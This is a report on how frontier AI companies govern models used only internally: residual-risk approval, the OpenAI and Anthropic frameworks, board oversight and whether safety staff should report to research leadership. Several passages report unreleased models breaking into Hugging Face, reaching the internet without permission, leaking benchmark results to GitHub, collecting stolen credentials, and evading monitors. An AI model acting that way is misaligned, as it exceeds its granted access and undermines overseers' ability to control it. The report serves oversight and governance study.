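# Safety responsibilities of research leadership when a company uses an experimental AI system internally

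## Experimental models inside the company and the people responsible for them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use new models in their own work before releasing them to customers. Staff use unreleased models to write software, run experiments, analyse the results or test other models. Some models are never released to customers. This practice is usually called internal deployment, which means making an AI model available for practical work only inside the company that developed it.

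The safety of using an experimental AI model inside a company depends mostly on the few people who decide when it is ready for staff, what it may access, who is told when it misbehaves and when to switch it off. The executive who runs model development takes part in nearly all of these decisions. That executive may be called chief research officer, chief scientist, or head of research and development, and this report uses "head of research" for all of them. The subject drew much wider attention in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models unavailable to the public had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

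### Where internal deployment begins and ends

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. The paper defines internal deployment as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", and most later writers have started from this definition. The paper covers only highly advanced models with broad abilities, since a small specialised tool rarely poses a severe risk.

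That definition distinguishes internal use from public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also distinguishes it from development. In their view, a model is in internal use once it performs tasks and generates value for the company, but not while engineers are still building it.

Under the usual definition, a model is internally deployed only while it is available exclusively inside the company. The internal deployment therefore ends when the company releases the model to the public, even if a copy keeps editing the code that trains the next model. For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines the category by the model's work, regardless of who else can use the model. It counts any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training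 data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. This broader definition seems right for questions of risk, but the narrower one is more useful for questions of accountability because it identifies the period when only the company's own people can see what the model does.

The period of internal use before release can be long. Stix and colleagues noted that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but opened it to the public only in early 2024. They expected companies to keep their best models internal for even longer, both to automate the work of AI researchers, who are scarce, and to keep competitors from seeing the models. Delaying a release for safety reasons may also leave a model in staff hands for longer, unless the company withdraws it from staff too. In November 2026 OpenAI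 said that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### OpenAI's three stages

The clearest public account of how a company divides up a model's life is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published on 18 November 2026. It sets out three stages:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with restricted privileges.
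- **Internal deployment.** OpenAI employees use the model for practical work.
- **External deployment.** The model becomes available to people and organisations more broadly.

A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. The company now trains its frontier models (the most capable ones) with no live internet access. In later stages, it relies more on the model's alignment (its disposition to do what its developers intend) and on controls in the surrounding system.

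Moving a model from research to internal deployment is therefore a large step. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the same post, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure once it is deployed internally. This step may change what the model can reach more than public release does, since public release mostly changes who can send it requests.

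The scheme has two weaknesses. First, serious harm can begin before the second stage. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI classifies as research. Second, the review checks a model only when it enters the second stage. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to other tools, without the fixed versions that paying customers demand. A model that passed review in March may have quite different permissions by June. However, OpenAI says that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, so its oversight continues after the review.

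### How internal use differs from public release

Models used internally often have looser safeguards than public ones. Public models refuse many harmful requests, and filters check their output. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which companies train to comply with any request because refusals get in the way of experiments. Kwon and Casper add that some employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions or change which tools it connects to. Stix and colleagues argued that this gap may persist because companies have less reason to worry about their reputation and customers when only staff use a model. They wrote in April 2025, with almost no public evidence about internal practice, and described their argument as speculative. OpenAI's monitoring in late 2026 suggests that the gap has narrowed, at least at one company. But refusals and filters mostly protect against malicious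 users, while internal monitoring is meant to catch a model doing something nobody asked for.

The second difference is that an internal research model may be able to read the company's private code, change it, and start training runs, while a customer's chatbot cannot run programs on the developer's servers. Stix and colleagues sorted these powers into reading, writing and executing, and warned that a model with all three could alter its own oversight mechanisms or those of its successor. Human review of each change is the normal check, but they doubted that reviewers could keep up with the volume of code that models would produce.

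Internal use has since grown a great deal. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a news analysis from July 2026, reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI had increased the share of computing power it spends on writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it used internally before release. The models that companies use internally now help to build their successors. A faulty or hostile model could alter a few numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards dead ends, and this would be hard to spot because nobody in research knows the right answer beforehand. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream"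 of external deployment because a public model can inherit faults from an internal one that outsiders never examined.

When a company uses a model only internally, no outside users can notice when something goes wrong. With a public model, customers complain, academics and journalists investigate, and competitors look for weaknesses, which often leads the company to fix the problem. In an example from Transformer, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI did not disclose this until at least ten weeks later, two months after it had celebrated the same model's work in mathematics.

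Outside scrutiny of internal use was rare until recently. Gomez, Buick and colleagues judged in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that existing outside checks largely missed the risks of using a model before release. A partial exception came a few months later from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). The finding is hedged and concerns only ability and motive, but it is still striking because these systems were in daily use at four companies.

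### Who does what

Five positions matter most for internal deployment. The usual pattern follows, but duties vary between companies, and at some companies several people share one position.

The board of directors is at the top of the line of accountability, the chain of people who make a risk decision, report it and answer for it. The board appoints the chief executive, asks whether the company is keeping risk within bounds, and can demand changes. At OpenAI, much of this falls to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The chief executive answers to the board for the whole company, including how it balances speed and caution when senior staff disagree.

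The head of research decides which models to train and how to divide computing power and staff among projects, and is responsible for the quality of the results. The heaviest users of an experimental model tend to work in the research department. The head of safety is responsible for finding out what a model might do wrong, designing safeguards, and advising whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The head of security, often titled chief information security officer, protects the company's code, networks and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and spies. The job has widened in 2026 because security staff must now also contain the company's own models.

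Published documents only partly show who holds these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, lists who may propose changes to its rules: the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and "executive leadership". The head of research is included only as a member of executive leadership. The framework makes a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance with California's frontier AI law, without specifying which person answers for a given decision. It also covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more precision. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*,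 companies that sign must clearly assign the oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk.

The people who make security decisions in practice can also differ from those whose titles suggest it. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a September 2026 New York Times report carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next, cites OpenAI employees who said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. By November, Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Both accounts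 rest on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, responsibility for security at OpenAI changed during 2026.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the right to decide, responsibility is the duty to do the work, and accountability is the duty to answer for the result to someone who can impose consequences. People often use the three words as if they meant the same thing.

Suppose a research team wants an unreleased model to merge its own changes into the code that trains the next model, without a person approving each one. Safety researchers are responsible for testing whether the model hides faults in its code, and security engineers are responsible for setting its permissions and logs. The head of research has the authority to approve such requests because the chief executive delegated it. If the model then slips a flaw into the training code, the head of research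 is accountable to the chief executive for the approval. The chief executive is still accountable to the board and must explain why the head of research was given that decision.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility similarly. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision.

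Problems arise when the duty to find risks, the authority to stop tests and accountability for the results are separated. The New York Times report describes two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They had taken on the duty of finding the problem but had no authority to stop the tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that the company added no extra security. Accountability can also fail when the person who must answer for a result knew too little to influence it, which is a risk for a chief executive who stays distant from security.

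### The position of the head of research

The head of research is usually the first senior person able to see a risk from an experimental model. According to Stix and colleagues, this is because companies learn much of what a new model can do by using it, so its faults tend to show up first in the daily work of the researchers who rely on it. By August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system was also escalating likely violations of critical security boundaries to the research teams, as well as to safety and security staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

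The head of research also has the strongest reason to keep the model in use, because it speeds up the department whose output they answer for. Safeguards slow that department down and use computing power. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's stricter rules for research environments had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These burdens have little effect on the head of safety and hardly any on the board.

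A head of research has reasons both to keep using an experimental model and to be cautious about it. A model that quietly corrupts experiments harms the head of research first, and a scandal can shut down far more work than a precaution would. Someone thinking about the department's long-term interests would therefore want to catch a bad model early. But the gain from continued use arrives every day and is easy to measure, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on another company, as it did on Hugging Face. This difference can influence even someone acting in good faith, for instance in how much evidence they want before calling an odd result a warning sign.

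The evidence from OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of "safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The emails that The New York Times saw are consistent with this allegation. But after the GitHub incident, OpenAI withdrew the model from its own staff, though no law required it to, and resumed using it only after improving its safeguards. An employee who posts as Roon said the company had taken down a well-loved system "at expense to internal acceleration". Neither episode shows what the head of research advised, so both are better evidence of the pressure on the company than of how that person responds to it.

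## Who has authority to accept or refuse a risk

Some risk remains however well a company tests a model, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Companies usually call this residual risk, and they describe how they decide in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks may accept residual risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive has shared the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who oversees compliance with the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The frameworks are clearer about releasing a model than about using it internally, and some decisions about internal use have no named owner.

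### How OpenAI's chain works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each ability, a model reaches the High threshold when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold when it creates a new kind of danger.

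A decision about a model then goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is thin, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
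4. The SAG recommends going ahead, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and suggests better ones.
5. OpenAI's leadership, defined as "the CEO or a person designated by them", makes the decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

The SAG decides a few things, including whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, but it only advises on whether to deploy a model. The leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The leadership can also act without the SAG, since the framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster".

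The SSC has a right to see how the process works and to look into decisions, but its review is optional, and leadership can go ahead without waiting for it. The lack of a required review matters more for internal deployment than for release. The board can withdraw a product that it thinks the company released too early, although some harm may already have happened. But if a model has spent three weeks editing the code that trains its successor, reversing the approval does not remove those edits.

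Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the role of employees is mostly limited to receiving information. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. The framework assigns no role specifically to the head of research, who can take part as a member of the group or as the chief executive's designated decision-maker.

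It is also unclear who now does the first step. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. That team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, the SAG can judge only the evidence that staff bring to it, so it depends heavily on the people who design the tests.

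### Which internal models OpenAI's rules cover

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It covers a model used only internally if the model is a "significant" agent, meaning a system that acts on its own over many steps, and is substantially more capable than earlier ones. The required safeguards also depend on the type of danger:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** At the High threshold, safeguards against misuse must be in place before external release.
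- **Hacking.** At the High threshold, OpenAI must also protect against a misaligned model before any large-scale internal deployment.
- **Speeding up AI research.** At the High threshold, the only listed requirement is security controls, which chiefly protect the model from theft and tampering.

The third rule is surprisingly weak, given that much of the internal use of experimental models is AI research. OpenAI may have assumed that a model so useful to researchers would also cross the hacking threshold and trigger the stronger rule. That has been true of its recent models, but the framework does not guarantee it.

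An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use, which the previous version had barely mentioned. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work. This seems right, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two reasonable groups could read that phrase very differently.

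OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to satisfy regulators, sets a lower bar for harm than the company's *Preparedness Framework*. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An accident that killed a hundred people would meet that bar but fall far short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for internal use, but OpenAI names no approver there and refers readers to the decision rules in the *Preparedness Framework*. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee these risks for European purposes, which adds a second board to the chain of authority.

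### The Astra case

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold. Its progress shows which parts of the chain outsiders can see.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early test results that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These events correspond to the first two steps, testing and deciding on the threshold. OpenAI was fairly cautious, because it began to act before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold.

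On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The SAG must apply this test in step four, and the leadership must then accept whatever risk is left. OpenAI released the model two days later.

Neither announcement names the person or group that accepted the risk. OpenAI writes "we" throughout and does not mention what the SAG recommended, whether the chief executive or a designated person decided, or whether the SSC reviewed the decision before release. These omissions do not mean that anyone skipped a step. The framework requires OpenAI to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and such a record may well exist.

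OpenAI accepted a substantial risk with Astra. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When researchers instructed Astra to evade those monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules without being told to. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept the risk on that evidence, so it would help to know who decided.

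Internal deployment involved a separate decision. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. After these tests, it restricted use of Astra for a period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. The system card's section on internal deployment does not identify who judged the tests or who ended the restricted period.

The case also exposed a gap in the framework over who decides what it requires. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it paused some of the work on Astra, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and described the new safeguards in blog posts. Those posts were arguably the specification the framework asked for,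 but on a stricter reading OpenAI should have revised the framework first. Nobody outside the leadership has clear authority to decide which reading is correct, although the SSC could review the question.

### Whether a newer framework has replaced the 2025 version

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would update the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The next day eWeek reported that another version was in preparation (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September, and it does not seem to have published a replacement by early December. The April 2025 decision rules therefore appear to be in force, although the company's safeguards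 have moved well beyond them.

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI described its three stages and wrote that decisions on a model's readiness for the next stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, with the SSC overseeing them. The 2025 framework, however, requires the SAG to review every deployment in scope. The looser wording may only reflect that many models moving between stages fall outside the framework. If it also applies to models inside the framework, the SAG has lost some of its standing, and OpenAI should say so when it publishes the new version.

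### Anthropic's chain

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original design. Anthropic set out capability levels, each with required safeguards, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

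Under version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, the chief executive and the RSO together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, they first had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with powers over Anthropic's board. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the trust. The board and trust therefore had more say over the rules than over individual decisions made under them.

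Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, is built largely around two kinds of document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set goals for the company's safety work. Risk Reports are periodic assessments of catastrophic risk across its models, and the policy has rules on their timing, contents, publication and external review. This has changed the main decision, which used to be whether one model had the safeguards its level required. Anthropic now argues in a Risk Report that the company's overall risk is acceptable.

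Risk Reports suit internal deployment fairly well because they do not depend on a product launch. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers some unreleased models and includes a section on the review that a model goes through before internal use. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that monitoring would probably catch much of the harm they tried to cause. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may find errors but cannot count as an independent opinion because Claude is the model family being assessed.

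In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the LTBT three new powers, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report, can approve the company's choice of reviewers, and is entitled to regular briefings. These powers are useful because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. They let the trust get a second opinion on a risk, but do not in themselves let it refuse the risk.

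The trust's larger power is to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, and it also advises the leadership on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* (October 2026). Anthropic (2026) states that the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. They therefore have less to gain from a fast launch than almost anyone else in the chain. But appointing directors is a slow way to influence whether staff may start using a model next week.

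### Why Anthropic wanted more flexibility

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of the RSP and found several small breaches. It had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and said the delay had made the tests better. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The policy also required a safety margin based on predictions of how much more capable a larger model would be, which Anthropic could not make with confidence. It concluded from these problems that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. It then extended the three-month interval to six months.

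These are sensible reasons for changing a testing schedule, but they do much less to justify dropping a commitment to pause. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from its plans for itself, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The idea seems to be that some precautions only work if rivals take them too, so a company that stops alone may lose influence without making anyone safer. Whether this is persuasive depends on how far ahead the company is and how quickly others would follow.

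*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 blog post by thezvi, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic's new RSP "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework for regulators has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of the company's costly decisions, including delaying its Mythos model. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution. They also illustrate Calvin's point, since under flexible rules the outcome depends on who is choosing.

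Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate, even if its Responsible Scaling Policy does not require it. The old rule settled part of that decision in advance, but the new one leaves it to the leadership, so the powers of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust matter more than before.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that these three companies published in 2025 were less specific about who can accept or refuse a risk. The descriptions here apply to those versions, and the rules may have changed in 2026.

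Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 requires a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous level of ability. An "appropriate" corporate governance body must approve the plan. The framework lists three internal councils as examples but doesn't specify which one makes the final decision. In September 2025 the company extended its reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's High threshold requires only security controls for this kind of use.

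Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, a leadership team makes the decision after research or product teams and, where needed, a broader group of reviewers have assessed the remaining risk. The framework is mostly about release, but it restricts access to models above its danger thresholds to a small number of staff, which indirectly limits internal use.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as weapons or hacking. An owner with a name is easier to hold to account than a committee. But being responsible for reducing a risk differs from having the authority to refuse it, and the document is much clearer about the first.

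| Company and rules | Evidence and advice | Who decides | Who can overrule or must hear | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Staff write reports; the SAG recommends | The chief executive or a designated person | The SSC can review; the board can reverse; employees can ask for a summary | Significant new agents, and any model at the Critical threshold |
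| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 (May 2025), with changes from 2026 | Staff write reports; since 2026, Risk Reports with some external review | The chief executive and the RSO, under version 2.2 | The board and LTBT had to hear first under 2.2; since April 2026 the LTBT can request external review | Yes, in Risk Reports, including some unreleased models |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025 | Staff write a response plan | An appropriate governance body, with three councils as examples | One of the councils reviews how the framework is working | Large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
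| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | Research or product teams, and other reviewers where needed | A leadership team | No separate body named | Indirectly, through limits on staff access |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | Risk owners for each danger | No clear decision-maker for accepting a risk | No separate body named | Very little |

### When the adviser is also the decider

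A safety recommendation is a better safeguard when the person who makes it cannot also approve it. OpenAI's framework separates the two roles but does not stop one person from filling both. The SAG, which makes the recommendations, consists of company leaders, and the chief executive may designate anyone to make the final decision, including a member of the SAG or the head of research, whose department wants the model. That might be harmless for a routine update, but it would be a poor arrangement for a model that could tamper with the company's training code.

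Anthropic combined the roles more openly. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer as well. Someone in that position understands the models far better than an outside compliance officer would and has the seniority to be heard, but is also checking work they helped to lead. Under version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive shared the decision, but both signatories belonged to the management that wanted the model to succeed.

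### The chief executive's last word

It is reasonable to argue that the chief executive should decide. The chief executive sees the whole company, including its finances, competition and legal exposure, and can order a research department to stop. If something goes wrong, the board has one person to ask about it. A committee with a veto could spread the blame so widely that nobody feels responsible, and it could block a safety measure as easily as a launch. OpenAI's framework also allows for urgent cases in which the chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the company's leadership must react immediately.

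The drawback is that every check below the chief executive depends on the chief executive's willingness to listen. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the SAG, may overrule it, and decides how much money and staff go into safeguards. Members who often recommend against deployment might not be reappointed when their one-year terms end. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the rules do little to prevent it.

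The board is supposed to correct for this, but it can do so only if it knows about the decision. Directors can learn about a release from the news, but they have no such backup for a model used only by staff, and OpenAI's framework does not require leadership to notify the SSC before internal use begins. Anthropic's version 2.2 did better here because it required the company to send certain decisions to the board and the LTBT before acting on them.

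### Decisions with no named owner

The most worrying gaps are decisions that are not clearly assigned to anyone. OpenAI's framework applies again after "any significant change in the deployment conditions" of a model that makes its earlier reports out of date. Connecting an internal agent to a new tool could easily qualify. The SAG settles doubtful cases, but under the framework nobody is responsible for noticing the change and bringing it to the group. In practice, that responsibility probably falls to the engineer who connects the tool, who may never have read the framework.

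During research, OpenAI can choose an early version of a model for review if it expects severe risk before release, but its framework does not specify who makes that choice. The Hugging Face break-in began at this stage.

In a third case, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are useful, but only OpenAI's own people check them, and the framework does not require the SSC to approve the decision. A chief executive under commercial pressure should not make that decision alone.

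### Board approval above a capability level

One way to limit the chief executive's power is to require the board's approval once a model passes a stated capability level. The company could not start internal deployment of such a model until the directors had seen the evidence and voted, while management would continue to decide on less capable models. The board would then have to act before the risk begins, and someone would have to write down the case for deployment in terms that non-specialists could follow.

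The objections to requiring board approval are mostly practical. Directors meet rarely, and few of them could judge a dispute about whether a monitor catches enough sabotage. They may come to approve whatever management proposes, in which case the vote adds delay and lets everyone involved deflect blame. A company also retrains its internal models often, so instead of approving each version, the board would need to approve a range of uses and limit what the model may access.

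It is harder to decide when a model has passed the level. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". If management makes that judgment, it also decides whether the board gets a vote. A better rule would treat a model as above the level whenever the company cannot confidently rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. It would also let the SAG or the RSO send the case to the board without the chief executive's consent, though this would not help much if the RSO were also a research leader.

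## Whether safety staff should report to the head of research

A company can put the staff who test an experimental model and judge its safeguards inside the research department, under the head of research, or outside it, with their own route to the chief executive or the board. Whoever they report to sets their pay, decides how much computing power they get and settles most of their disputes.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. Anthropic's chief science officer oversees the company's safety rules. The main argument for both arrangements is that safety staff need to work close to the models. Accident investigations in other industries suggest that this closeness has drawbacks, but also that a separate safety department achieves little without its own money, information and authority.

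### The same dispute under two arrangements

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model, when it writes code, sometimes switches off the logs that monitors rely on. The research department wants to spend two weeks training a fix and keep using the model in the meantime. The tester thinks staff should stop using it today.

If safety staff work inside research, the head of safety takes a problem to the head of research, who can settle it that afternoon. The tester probably caught the problem early, because safety staff and researchers use the same unreleased versions. The tester probably also knows which engineer can fix it. But if the head of research decides to carry on, the argument normally ends there. The head of safety could go over their boss's head, but few people do that more than once or twice, so the chief executive may never learn that anyone disagreed.

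If safety and research are separate departments at the same level, the chief executive hears both sides from two people of similar rank. However, researchers have less reason to tell another department about half-finished models, so safety staff may see the experimental system only after the important choices are made. A chief executive who has to settle every dispute will also tire of it and start asking the two departments to resolve them on their own.

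Companies can combine the two arrangements, for example by keeping safety staff in research and giving their leader the right to speak to the board. That right is less useful than it seems if the head of research still writes the leader's appraisal.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often organise risk work by the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version in 2020. Applied to an AI company, it would look roughly like this:

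- The first line does the work and manages its risks. These are the researchers who train and use the model.
- The second line gives expert advice, monitors the first line and challenges it. Safety and security staff belong here.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and answers to the board.

The Three Lines Model is compatible with safety staff reporting to the head of research, but does not require it. The Institute of Internal Auditors allows companies to blend the first two lines and treats both as part of management, with only the auditors outside it. A safety team under the chief executive would not be fully independent either, because the chief executive also wants the AI system to succeed.

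The model is more useful for working out the drawbacks of each choice. If a company merges the second line into the first, nobody between the researchers and the chief executive has the job of disagreeing, and the company has to rely more heavily on audit. AI companies have little experience of that, and in 2025 Gomez, Buick and colleagues were still proposing how such a company might set up an internal audit function. If the second line stays separate, the company gets slower decisions and worse information.

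AI safety staff also do two jobs that other industries tend to keep apart. They build safeguards, such as monitors, sandboxes and training that makes a model better behaved, and they judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Building safeguards is first-line work that makes sense to do next to the people training the model, while judging them is second-line work. An engineer who has spent six months building a monitor is badly placed to say that it is inadequate, whoever they report to. People arguing over where "the safety team" belongs often treat these two jobs as one.

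### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

*OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published by Wired on 10 July 2026, reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had announced in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. AI Datum Point's newsletter commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. If so, an objection from the safety teams passes through two research executives before it reaches Sam Altman.

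Chen gave two reasons. He wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired in a statement that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Events unfolding that week lend Chen's first reason some support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. They had the affected system rebuilt, and the company restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board, and on the day Wired published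 its story an agent was collecting stolen credentials for Hugging Face. Better coordination might have prevented this, but OpenAI did not identify the team that saw the early signs. Its remedy was clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who must respond, which a company can write under any reporting structure.

The faster schedule is also a reason to keep the teams separate, because a research leader with a release every few weeks has more cause to treat a safety objection as a delay. In published remarks, Chen explains how safety staff will take part in decisions but does not say what happens when they lose an argument and still think they are right.

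According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so the change was less new than some of the coverage implied. Heidecke had already been responsible for both aligning models and testing them for dangerous abilities, so the job already combined building and judging. OpenAI gave the safety teams to Glaese, whose background was in alignment rather than in making models more powerful.

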